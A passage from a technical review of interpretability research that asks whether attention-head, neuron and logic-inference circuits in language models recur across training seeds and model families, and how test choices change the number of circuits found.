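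Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads matter more in later layers. To test this, they set each head's output to zero, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated the rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, with a negative trend. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a single layer provides little evidence. They suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate, which would be a serious problem for interpretability, but the evidence for it is weak.

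The residual stream scored much higher on stability than the heads that write to it. For the stream, Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the representations of each pair of prompts are in one model and checks whether the same pairs are similar in the other. CKA appropriately ignores rotations of the stream. But the heads were scored by the cosine between attention patterns, which is on a different scale, so the stream's higher score doesn't show that it is more reproducible. Different heads could plausibly produce similar streams, since the model's output depends on the sum of their contributions, but these figures don't establish that they do.

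### Neurons that return

An older study of neurons did include a baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which a Stanford project had trained with different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for the neuron in each other model that correlated with it most strongly. They then repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons at random within each layer, which gives an approximate rotation of the layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

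$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. Taking the best of many candidates inflates both terms, so most of the inflation cancels.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they noted that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They could not fully explain why it was higher in GPT-2 small than in the larger GPT-2 medium.

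The neurons that reappeared usually had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma in the previous token, and others to medical text. Most of these neurons are inactive on most tokens and respond strongly to a few. Neurons also tended to have their best match at a similar depth in the other model, as heads did in the later study.

This is good evidence that at least some individual parts are reproducible. It doesn't mean that 96% to 99% of what a model learns is peculiar to one seed. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several levels of universality and tested the most specific, in which single components do the same specialised work in different models. Two runs could represent the same information in different combinations of neurons, and most of those neurons would then fail the test. However, even a perfect correlation shows only that two neurons respond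 to the same inputs, and their outgoing weights could still differ.

### Two heads that carry the answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to compare the same five GPT-2 small models on IOI. Each test uses a pair of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. For example, the base prompt repeats "John", so the answer is "Mary", and the donor prompt repeats "Mary", so the answer is "John".

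He and colleagues ran the model on the base prompt but gave a set of heads $S$ the outputs they have on the donor prompt, at the last token only. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John". Its success rate over 2,048 prompt pairs is $\mu_S$, and the number of heads needed at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

They tested each of the 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads in every model. In the earlier searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, much of the disagreement came from the search itself, which testing every head and pair avoids.

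| Model | Best single head's success rate | Best pair's success rate | Smallest set that exceeds 0.9 | Heads needed to exceed 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 8.0, 10.7 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 8.6, 10.0 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |

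In each of the five models that differ only in seed, exactly one pair of heads exceeds the 0.9 threshold. At 0.95, three of the models still need two heads, and the other two models need three heads. All five models get at least 98.9% of the prompts right.

The difference between two heads and three is less meaningful than it looks. With 2,048 prompt pairs, a success rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the head pairs for seeds 49 and 343 only just pass, and would fail at a threshold of 0.91. The number of heads needed also varies at least as much within a single run as it does between seeds. He and colleagues followed seed 21 from halfway through training to the end, and the best pair's success rate moved between 0.937 and 0.963. At a threshold of 0.95, the model therefore needed two heads, then three, then two again, while its accuracy hardly changed.

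The best pair in OpenAI's GPT-2 small succeeds less than half the time, so far below the range for the five seeds that no small change of threshold could remove the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, though, because the recipe also differed. The Stanford models learned from an open reconstruction of OpenAI's training data, and they scale down attention scores in later layers, which GPT-2 doesn't. The recipe is the likelier cause of the gap, because the gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, but a single model from OpenAI's recipe isn't enough to prove it.

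### Whether the five pairs match

Head numbers in the table are arbitrary labels, so only the layers can be compared across models. In four of the five models the pair is in layers 8 and 10, counting from 0, and in the fifth it is in layers 8 and 9. Only 1.4% of all possible pairs of heads are in layers 8 and 10, or 8% if we consider only the last five layers. Some of the task's organisation by depth therefore does seem to reappear when training is repeated.

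Layer 8 is also within the range of depths where Bali and colleagues found the least stable attention patterns, although layers 9 and 10 are deeper than that range. The two results are compatible, because a head might have a rather different attention pattern on ordinary text in each run and still do a similar job on IOI sentences. The reverse is also possible, so neither measure can replace the other.

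It is harder to tell whether the heads play the same roles. In OpenAI's model, all three heads in the smallest set are S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. The pair in each Stanford model has one head in layer 8, where OpenAI's model has two of its four S-inhibition heads, and one in layer 9 or 10, where OpenAI's model has its name movers. Depth is weak evidence that each pair consists of an S-inhibition head and a name mover, and a high joint success rate doesn't show what either head does alone. To find out, researchers would have to check where each head attends and which logits it changes.

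The intervention also can't show that the two heads are connected. Suppose the head in layer 8 normally feeds the head in layer 10. When He and colleagues replace the outputs of both, the layer 10 head's output stays at its donor value whatever the layer 8 head sends it. The layer 8 head can then affect the answer only through other components or by writing directly to the model's output, so the intervention would succeed just as often if the two heads weren't connected.

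The two heads could not do IOI alone either. Their donor outputs come from a run of the full model, in which other components have already found the repeated name. The test shows that the two heads together carry most of the information that distinguishes the prompts at the last token. This requirement differs from faithfulness, which is why two heads can be enough here even though the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26.

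The pair is the unique smallest set in each model. However, a set of three heads that doesn't include both members of the pair might also exceed the threshold, and need all three heads to do so. A model could then have several minimal solutions, as in the six-neuron module described earlier.

### Thirty recurrent networks

He and colleagues ran a similar test on 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in six hidden units. The networks learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate.

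To find out which units hold the running answer, He and colleagues let a network read three bits, then replaced the values of some units with the values they have after a different three-bit sequence. The network then read the rest of the original sequence. The intervention succeeds if the final answer is correct for the substituted bits followed by the rest of the sequence. With a threshold of 0.9, ten networks required replacing two units, nineteen required three and one required four.

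Reordering the units can't turn a set of two into a set of three, so these differences aren't relabelling. They do depend on the threshold, as in the language models. In one network, the number of units carrying the answer fell from four to three partway through training because the success rate of one set crossed 0.9, though accuracy was 100% before and after. These networks confirm that perfect accuracy doesn't determine how many units carry the answer, but they are tiny and aren't transformers, so they don't show how often transformers will differ.

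### Runs that take another route

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer, so the heads within a layer cannot be reordered between training runs. One task was to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head puts about 98% or more of its attention on the opening bracket that needs closing. On harder versions of the task, masking this one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 97 percentage points, while masking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

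Sharma and colleagues describe this routing as stable across seeds, but they also refer to "solution multiplicity" in the bracket task, which implies that not every run arrived at the same solution. The difference between runs is clearer in their other task, where a verb has to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns in between. They trained four models that differed only in seed, and all were more than 99% accurate. Masking the second-layer connection between subject and verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of them but not in the fourth, which must be able to get at least some of its answers by another route.

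Here, retraining produced a model that depends differently on the same connection. Similarly, in the Markov-chain models near the 94-chain boundary, the seed alone could determine whether a model learned induction. But four runs are far too few to estimate how common such exceptions are. The fourth model might also have the same connection plus a backup, in which case its circuit would contain the others' circuit instead of replacing it.

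In models trained on ordinary text, the random seed can also change which heads specialise. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in the third layer attend from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning. Ablating them made the model's representations of ambiguous words match human judgements less well, and the effect was larger than when the other two heads in that layer were ablated.

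When the developmental analysis was repeated on nine runs of Pythia-14M with different seeds, the runs reportedly differed in how heads specialise. This is weaker evidence of different circuits than the agreement experiment, because differences in which head specialises may partly reflect how the heads are numbered. The model is also poor at the task, and its representations explain only 15% of the variation in human judgements.

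A further test by Rivière and Trott shows how easily two heads can appear to match. On the original sentences, both third-layer heads attend to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When the phrase becomes "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attends to "friendly", but the other attends mainly to "of" because it largely follows the previous token. A researcher who compared two training runs using only the original sentences could pair these heads and wrongly conclude that the same disambiguation head had reappeared.

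### Similar development in four runs

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the development of whole models instead of matching parts. They trained a two-layer, attention-only model with 3 million parameters four times, changing the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each head and each token in its context, they calculated a susceptibility,

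$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\Delta L,\; \ell - L\right)$$

Here $L$ is the model's overall loss, $\Delta L$ is the change in that loss when small random changes are made only to that head's weights, and $\ell$ is the loss on the token. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that damage the head tend to raise the loss on this token more than the average loss.

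The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang, Baker and colleagues projected these onto a two-dimensional map designed to keep tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Word beginnings, numbers, repeated sequences and other kinds of token occupy different parts of the map. In all four runs, the same kinds of token appeared in roughly the same places, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. Earlier work with these models had also used susceptibilities to identify the heads of the induction circuit in all four runs, which suggests that every run learned that circuit.

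The similarity of the maps is weaker evidence about individual heads. In the main run, one direction accounts for 95% of the variation in susceptibilities at the end of training, and a token's position along it mostly reflects its average susceptibility over all heads. Two runs could match on that average and still divide the work among their heads quite differently. A map based on distances between tokens also stays the same under any rotation of the 16 numbers, and most rotations mix heads together instead of just reordering them.

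### How strict a match the evidence supports

None of these results establishes that complete circuits in separately trained language models match part for part, with the same connections and roles. The three agreement models that depend on the same connection come closest. Each has only one head in the second layer, and interventions confirm that the connection does the same job in all three. But this result covers only that connection and doesn't establish how the first layer prepares the information.

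The GPT-2 pairs from He and colleagues are the best candidates in a model trained on ordinary text. They partly meet the condition about function because each pair carries the answer when transferred from another prompt, but their individual roles and wiring remain unresolved. The attention-pattern scores, neuron correlations and token maps show only similarity.

The evidence against a match varies in the same way. In the recurrent networks, the smallest sets of units at a given threshold don't match one-to-one, and the fourth agreement model lacks a dependence that the other three have. A low stability score in a middle layer doesn't rule out a match, because heads that do the same job might show different patterns on unrelated text.

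A strict standard is also much harder for larger circuits to meet, even if each head is highly reproducible. Suppose each head had a 90% chance of having a true counterpart in another run, independently of the others. A two-head circuit would return intact 81% of the time. A 26-head circuit like the one for IOI would do so only 6% of the time, even though more than 23 of its heads would return on average. The real figure could be much higher, because heads that develop together probably don't reappear independently.

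## Whether basic logical inference has a reproducible circuit

The retraining studies tested almost no tasks that resemble logical inference. Three other studies have looked for logic circuits in language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found similar steps in several model families, but none compared the circuits of two models that differ only in random seed.

### Finding the fact that answers a question

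In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) used short problems in propositional logic, which combines true or false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". In a typical problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies U", the facts are that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and the model has to find the truth value of R. After a few worked examples, it has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "P is true". Hong and colleagues analysed only the first token, "P", because the model already has to find the right rule and check the facts against it to produce that token.

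They searched for the circuit by changing the question from R to U, which changes the first token of the proof from "P" to "S". They then gave one head at a time the activations it has on the changed prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "P" to "S". In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, they identified 13 heads that work in four steps:

1. At "R" in the question, four rule-locating heads attend to the rule that ends in R. The main one, head 19.11, puts over 85% of its attention on that earlier "R".
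2. At the colon just before the answer, three mover heads attend to the "R" in the question and bring forward what the first group stored there. Changing the question alters what these heads copy, but not where they attend.
3. Four fact-processing heads attend from the colon to the facts. Head 26.12 puts about 60% of its attention on "P is true".
4. Two decision heads attend to the answer itself. Head 30.9 puts about 80% of its attention on "P".

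(The percentages leave out attention to the worked examples.)

A second intervention supports the first step. Swapping the order of the two rules changes where a head should attend but not the answer. When Hong and colleagues replaced heads' keys with those from the swapped prompt, the damage was greatest for the rule-locating heads.

They found the same four groups in Mistral-7B, which comes from a different company. To test whether the heads were sufficient, they ran each model on the original prompt but fixed the activations of all other heads, from the question onwards, to their values on the changed prompt. They divided the gap between the logits of "P" and "S" by the gap in the intact model. A ratio of 1 means the model answers the original question as strongly as usual, and −1 means it answers the changed question instead. The whole circuit scored 0.98 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Gemma-2-9B.

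| Group of heads | Mistral-7B: heads (layers) | Ratio without them | Gemma-2-9B: heads (layers) | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 5 (9–14) | −1.02 | 4 (19–23) | −0.97 |
| Mover | 3 (13–15) | −0.99 | 3 (20–24) | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 3 (14–16) | −0.25 | 4 (24–26) | 0.17 |
| Decision | 4 (17–19) | −0.89 | 2 (28–30) | −1.11 |

This is good evidence that both models solve the problem in similar steps, but the circuits aren't the same under the strict definition. Mistral's has 14 heads (head 14.26 belongs to two groups) and Gemma's has 13, so the heads can't be matched one to one. Hong and colleagues describe the circuits as "analogous but not identical". They worked mostly from attention patterns and didn't compare the connections between heads in the two models.

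### Choosing a rule and applying it

The sufficiency test shows that the circuit can choose the right rule but hardly tests whether the circuit can apply it. The original and changed prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the heads outside the circuit still have correct information about both. The score also compares "P" only with "S", not with "Q", so a circuit that selected the rule "P or Q implies R" and then output either P or Q could score well without using the facts.

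The results without the fact-processing heads fit this interpretation. In Gemma, the ratio without those heads is 0.17, which is more than halfway from −1 to 1. The remaining heads still favor the right rule's premise, even without the group that is supposed to process the facts.

Hong and colleagues did test the facts separately, by making P false and Q true so that the correct first token became "Q". In Mistral, replacing the keys shared by heads 16.12 to 16.15 moved the model's preference about 34% of the way from "P" to "Q", far more than replacing any other set of keys. This supports the role they assign to the fact-processing heads, two of which are in that group. In Gemma, however, two heads outside the 13-head circuit, 23.13 and 27.15, also responded strongly to the change in facts. Changing the facts would therefore probably identify a circuit with different heads than changing the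 question does.

The best candidates for heads that are specific to logic come from Gemma-2-27B. Hong and colleagues tested this larger model on problems with both "and" and "or", and it wrote correct proofs 86% of the time. If P is true and Q is false, the proof should start with "P is true" when the rule is "P or Q implies R", and with "Q is false" when the rule is "P and Q implies R". By switching between "and" and "or", they identified two heads, 23.13 and 23.31, that attend to this word in the relevant rule and strongly affect the decision heads.

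Hong and colleagues didn't find operator heads in Gemma-2-9B, but they analysed it and Mistral-7B only on problems with "or", because both models did worse with "and". A model can solve problems that all use "or" without reading the operator, so the smaller models might have operator heads that this task doesn't use. The 27B model also has some fact-processing heads that affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. Hong and colleagues caution that their analysis of the 27B model is less thorough, and they report sufficiency scores only for the two smaller models.

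### A different solution in small transformers

Transformers can solve such problems in ways other than the four steps. Hong and colleagues also trained small attention-only transformers from scratch on a version with longer chains of rules. The smallest design that was always right had three layers with three heads each. For the simpler type of question, which has no "and" or "or", it computed the answer by the end of the second layer, where a linear classifier could read it from the residual stream with over 97% accuracy.

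The second layer also writes a signal that indicates the question type to the third layer. When Hong and colleagues subtracted this signal on the simpler questions, the model consistently gave the first token of the harder question's answer. Adding the signal on the harder questions redirected the third layer's attention as expected, but in over 90% of cases the model didn't give the right answer to the simpler question. So the signal controls where the third layer attends, but the answer must come from elsewhere.

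The pretrained models do little of this work before they reach the question, and they use separate heads for separate steps. The small models differ from them in size, training data and problem length, so we can't say which of these causes the difference. But the small models show that a transformer can solve the task without the four-step circuit.

### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2 medium

A syllogism draws a conclusion about two terms from their relation to a third. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the next token should be "C". They counted an answer as right if the model gave "C" a higher probability than "B", so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each, scored 67%.

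They used two kinds of altered prompt. One replaces the second "B" with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises. The other replaces all the letters, which shows how information about each term reaches the end of the prompt. The circuit they found corrects a mistake that the model would otherwise make:

- The prompt ends in "A are", which earlier came before "B". A few heads in layers 9 to 12 therefore attend to the first "B" and promote it, much as an induction head would.
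- At the second "B", four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 register that this term has occurred before.
- At "C", head 11.10 attends to the second "B" and writes a signal that lowers the logit of "B".
- Later heads carry this signal and the identity of "C" to the end of the prompt, where "C" overtakes "B".

Ablating these heads steadily reduced the model's preference for "C". Keeping them and setting all other heads to their averages fully restored this preference. The circuit also worked when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All … are" to "Each … is".

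Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit on all 15 syllogisms that are valid whatever the terms mean. It was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. They conclude that the model has reasoning mechanisms that transfer between forms, and that where the circuit applies depends on the model's accuracy.

Negation fits the results slightly better. The circuit was sufficient for all five forms without "no" or "not", including "Some A are B. All B are C", on which the model scored only 43%. It wasn't sufficient for any of the ten forms with either word, and was necessary for only five of them. The model's accuracy on these ten was at most 59%, so low accuracy could still explain part of the failure. On "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", the model chose the right term only 4% of the time, far worse than guessing.

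### Whether suppressing a repeated term is inference

In all 15 forms, the right answer is the only term that appears exactly once in the text before the answer. A circuit that suppresses repeated terms could therefore answer correctly every time without using the meaning of "all" or "some". The model doesn't follow this shortcut perfectly, since its accuracy varies between forms. But the shortcut could explain why a circuit found on one form works on others.

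Replacing the second "B" doesn't separate the two explanations, because it removes the repetition and also makes the argument invalid. Invalid syllogisms that keep the repetition would be a better control. In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", the term "B" still occurs twice and "C" once, but "all A are C" doesn't follow. If the same heads promoted "C" just as strongly there, we should call them a circuit for avoiding repetition. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, though they do say that the mechanism differs from applying abstract rules of inference.

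Replacing letters with words weakened the case for a purely logical circuit. The circuit was still sufficient to restore the model's performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal". When a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was necessary but no longer sufficient.

Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads bring in knowledge about the words. To check this, they replaced the first term, which shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. The average gap between the two logits didn't change when the terms were letters, but it fell by 0.66 when they were words. That drop was about three times the size of the original gap, so the model went from slightly preferring the right answer to preferring the wrong one. The effect varied widely between prompts, with a reported spread of ±1.27.

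They also looked for the same pattern of suppression in other models:

| Models | Accuracy with letters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 19%, 0% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | 100%, 100% | Suppression at the last token instead of at "C" |

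Pythia-1B has a compatible pattern but usually gives the wrong answer, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a model has a working circuit. Kim and colleagues also picked each model's suppression head by hand, based on its effect and position, which makes a resemblance easier to find. The two Qwen models have a different arrangement and perfect accuracy, so models can solve this task without suppressing "B" at the same point. Within the GPT-2 family, suppression looked similar at all sizes, but more heads seemed to contribute in larger models.

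### Eleven rules in four models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared strategy instead of a particular circuit. Their problems cover 11 rules of propositional logic and take one or two steps to solve. In a typical problem, A is true and B is false, and the model must give the value of "not A or not B". They ran every analysis with the facts before the logical expression and again with the facts after it.

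The study paired each problem with an altered version that has the opposite answer, and kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model | Accuracy, facts first | Pairs kept, facts first | Pairs kept, expression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

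A model that guessed at random would get both versions right 25% of the time, so the figures for Llama and Mistral are not high. Suppose Llama can solve some of the problems and guesses on the rest. It would need to solve only about 18% to keep 38.4% of pairs, and more than half of the kept pairs would be lucky guesses. The same calculation gives about 60% lucky guesses for Mistral and 11% for Qwen3-8B, with the facts first. These are rough estimates because real errors aren't random, but the filter doesn't guarantee that the Llama and Mistral results describe successful reasoning.

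Chen, Yan and colleagues found the same three phases in all four models. Removing information from the facts did the most damage in early layers, from the expression in middle layers, and from the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when they moved the expression before the facts.

The pattern is robust, but it may have little to do with logic. A transformer has to gather the relevant information near the end of the prompt before it can answer, so many tasks that involve looking up facts might show the same phases. A comparison with a non-logical task would have helped settle this.

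They also sorted the important heads into three types. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information from a clause or expression at its last token. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or question back to the words "True" and "False".

Every model had all three types of head, but the method made this likely. It scored each selected head for the three types and assigned it to the type with the highest score, so every selected head had to be one of the three. It also selected many heads, including 370 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B and 314 of the 1,024 in Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues' circuit in another version of Mistral-7B has only 14 heads.

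The phases recur in all three model families, but ablations give causal evidence that the three types of head do distinct work mainly in the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3, removing heads of any one type did far more damage than removing heads outside the classification. In Llama, removing the top eight heads of a type lowered accuracy from about 60% to 55%, with little difference between types. In Mistral, removing heads outside the classification was also very damaging.

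### What the logic circuits share

The table compares the roles in the three studies. A dash means that the study didn't report such a role.

| Role | Hong and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Chen, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a term with its earlier occurrence | Rule-locating heads | Induction heads | – |
| Carry information forward | Mover heads | Later mover heads | Transmission heads |
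| Suppress a wrong candidate | – | Head 11.10 | – |
| Attend to the answer | Decision heads | Heads that copy "C" | – |
| Read stated truth values | Fact-processing heads | – | Fact-retrieval heads |
| Read "and" or "or" | Two heads in Gemma-2-27B | – | – |
| Mark the ends of clauses | – | – | Splitting heads |

Hong and colleagues' propositional circuit and the syllogism circuit share only the general operations of matching repeated terms, moving information and copying an answer. Even the rule-locating heads may be less specialised than their name suggests. At "R" in the question, they attend to the earlier "R", as a duplicate-token head would, and to the full stop after it, as an induction head would. Running them on repeated random tokens would show whether they are general matching heads.

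The shared operations also appear in the IOI circuit, which may help explain why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in the Gemma-2 models when it compared whole components. The role most specific to propositional problems is reading stated truth values, which both propositional studies found. The syllogisms don't state truth values, so they couldn't have revealed this role. Only the operator heads respond to the logical word itself, and researchers have reported them in a single model.

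None of the three studies analysed both syllogisms and propositional problems in the same model, so we can't tell from them whether a model has one circuit for logical inference or a separate circuit for each kind.

### No search for a second circuit

None of the studies looked for a second circuit that overlaps little with the first, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did for IOI, and their ablations can't rule one out. When Hong and colleagues remove a group of heads from the circuit, they keep all heads outside it fixed at their values from the changed prompt, so an alternative route through those heads can't work.

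Kim and colleagues' necessity test is more informative because it removes heads from the otherwise intact model. The resulting drop in performance is evidence against a complete backup circuit that uses none of these heads. But two circuits can share the same heads and connect them differently, as the paired IOI circuits in GPT-2 small mostly do. Small networks trained on Boolean functions often have many valid circuits, so a logic circuit in a larger model may not be unique even if researchers have described only one.

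### No comparison across seeds

None of the three studies replicates a logic circuit across seeds. Hong and colleagues came closest by training a small transformer with three seeds. All three runs converged, but the paper describes a single mechanism and doesn't report whether each run learned it. With two heads per layer instead of three, some seeds failed to converge, so the seed can determine whether a small model learns the task.

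Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-2 medium with a version trained further on argumentative texts, and found nearly identical activation patterns. This comparison doesn't test reproducibility either, because the second model started from the first one's trained weights.

As with induction heads, agreement between model families is indirect evidence about what retraining would produce. Retrained versions of Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B would probably have heads for the same four steps, but we can't predict how many heads would perform each step, how they would connect, or whether some runs would result in a different solution.

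### An experiment that could settle it

The syllogism task is the easiest to start with because suitable models already exist. Pythia-410M gets 99% of the symbolic syllogisms right, and the public PolyPythias collection includes nine more training runs of it with different seeds. The five Stanford versions of GPT-2 medium would be a useful second group, since they have nearly the same architecture as the model in which Kim and colleagues found their circuit.

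The experiment could go as follows:

1. Measure each run's accuracy on valid and invalid syllogisms. Analyse the runs that fail separately, so that a missing ability doesn't count as a different circuit.
2. Search for the circuit several times within each run, using new letters each time, as a baseline for comparing runs.
3. Pair the heads of different runs one to one, using both their attention patterns and their effects on the logits of "B" and "C". Allow matches between nearby layers, and check for heads that have split in two.
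4. Compare circuits from different runs using these pairs. If they overlap as much as repeated searches of one run do, retraining has made no detectable difference.
5. Map each run's circuit onto the other runs, ablate everything outside it, and measure its faithfulness. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers would provide a baseline.
6. Make the same change at the same step in each run, such as giving the suppression head the input it would receive if "B" had not been repeated. Runs with the same mechanism should change their answers in the same way.
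7. Search each run again with a penalty on reusing edges, to find out whether it has a second circuit.

The fifth and sixth steps could give different results. If a mapped circuit fails but the runs respond alike to every intervention, they probably share a mechanism that is laid out differently in each. If they respond differently, retraining has produced a different mechanism, even if all the runs are equally accurate.

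Ten runs would be enough to reveal common differences but not rare ones. Even if all ten had the same circuit, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because at that rate the probability of ten matches in a row would be $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

For propositional problems, researchers would have to train their own models, because the circuits that Hong and colleagues found are in models that take far too much compute to retrain many times. Their three-layer transformer takes much less. They trained each small model on a single graphics processor, and the full set took two to three days, so fifty runs would be feasible. Researchers could test each run precisely by subtracting the signal that its own second layer sends to the third. If the run learned the same mechanism, the model should then answer the other type of question.

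## How the choice of test changes the number of circuits found

Published results on whether circuits are unique differ sharply, even for IOI in GPT-2 small. He and colleagues found exactly one sufficient pair of heads in each of five versions of the model, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports 20 circuits that share only a few edges. Both results can be right because the studies used different tests.

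### One pair of heads and twenty sets of edges

The last column of the table says whether anyone has varied that choice alone on IOI.

| Choice | He and colleagues | *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | Varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts counted | 144 attention heads | About 32,500 edges | Yes, for pairs of edge circuits |
| Intervention | Chosen heads take their values from a second prompt | Everything outside the circuit is zero | Yes, with ACDC |
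| Token positions | Last token only | All tokens | No |
| Threshold | Changes the answer on over 90% of prompt pairs | None fixed; the search weighs accuracy against size | Yes, for heads |
| Minimality | Smallest set, after testing every head and pair | Not required | No |

The models differ too. The unique pairs come from Stanford's versions of GPT-2 small, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched OpenAI's original, in which the smallest sufficient set has three heads. The difference in models changes the size of the set but can't explain why there are twenty sets instead of one.

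Much more of the difference could come from which parts are counted and how the test intervenes on them. When He and colleagues swap a head's output, the new value reaches every later component, so two circuits that connect the same heads differently count as one. The swapped heads also need only carry the answer at the last token, whereas an edge circuit has to do the whole task with everything else set to zero. The low-overlap circuits for IOI share 4% of their edges but 64% of their components, which suggests that counting heads would yield far fewer distinct circuits.

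Requiring circuits to be minimal at a threshold of 90% accuracy would also rule out all 20, because the 11 edges common to all of them are enough to exceed that threshold.

But the two tests don't just describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. All 20 circuits contain the same three-edge circuit, which passes through head 10.7 and includes none of the three heads that He and colleagues identified in the same model. With the rest of the model set to zero, a circuit can do most of IOI without those heads. Measuring how much each choice contributes would require running both tests on one model and changing one row of the table at a time.

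### Scoring components or single edges

After a search returns a list of edges, researchers must decide which edges to keep when measuring how well the circuit works. Edge-level scoring keeps only the listed edges. Source-level scoring keeps all outgoing edges of every component with at least one listed outgoing edge, including edges the search rejected.

Source-level scoring can add many edges to a circuit because it keeps every outgoing edge of each source it includes. Pythia-1.4B has 409 possible sources (the input, plus 16 heads and one MLP in each of 24 layers) and 80,581 edges, an average of 197 outgoing edges per source. ACDC's circuit for the copying task in this model has about 2,100 edges. If these came from 200 different sources, source-level scoring would keep about 39,000 edges, nearly half of the model's total.

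In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level scoring raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with edge-level scoring. A set of edges that fails on its own can therefore pass as a faithful circuit. Source-level scoring can make the number of circuits look too high, because many inadequate sets pass, or too low, because two circuits with the same sources get the same score however they are wired.

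The paper notes that most earlier comparisons scored whole components, including the study of IOI across the Pythia models and the study of heads shared between tasks in GPT-2 medium. Those studies are evidence that heads recur, but not that the edges between them do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* scores single edges, so inflation from scoring whole components can't explain its results.

### What replaces a removed part

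Yavuz shows how much a result can depend on the replacement value. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 MLP neurons for their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the answer margin (the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons matter for recalling capitals.

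Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations are nearly the same for every question. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically deviate by 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing them removes a near-constant signal that the rest of the model relies on, whereas using values from another question barely changes the activations. There is no sign that the neurons carry information about any particular city.

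The number of circuits found depends on what replaces the neurons' values. When the values were set to zero, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets that produced at least half of the full group's effect, and in eight of the ten questions some of these subsets had no neurons in common. When the values were replaced with those from other questions, even the full group had no effect, so there were no circuits to count.

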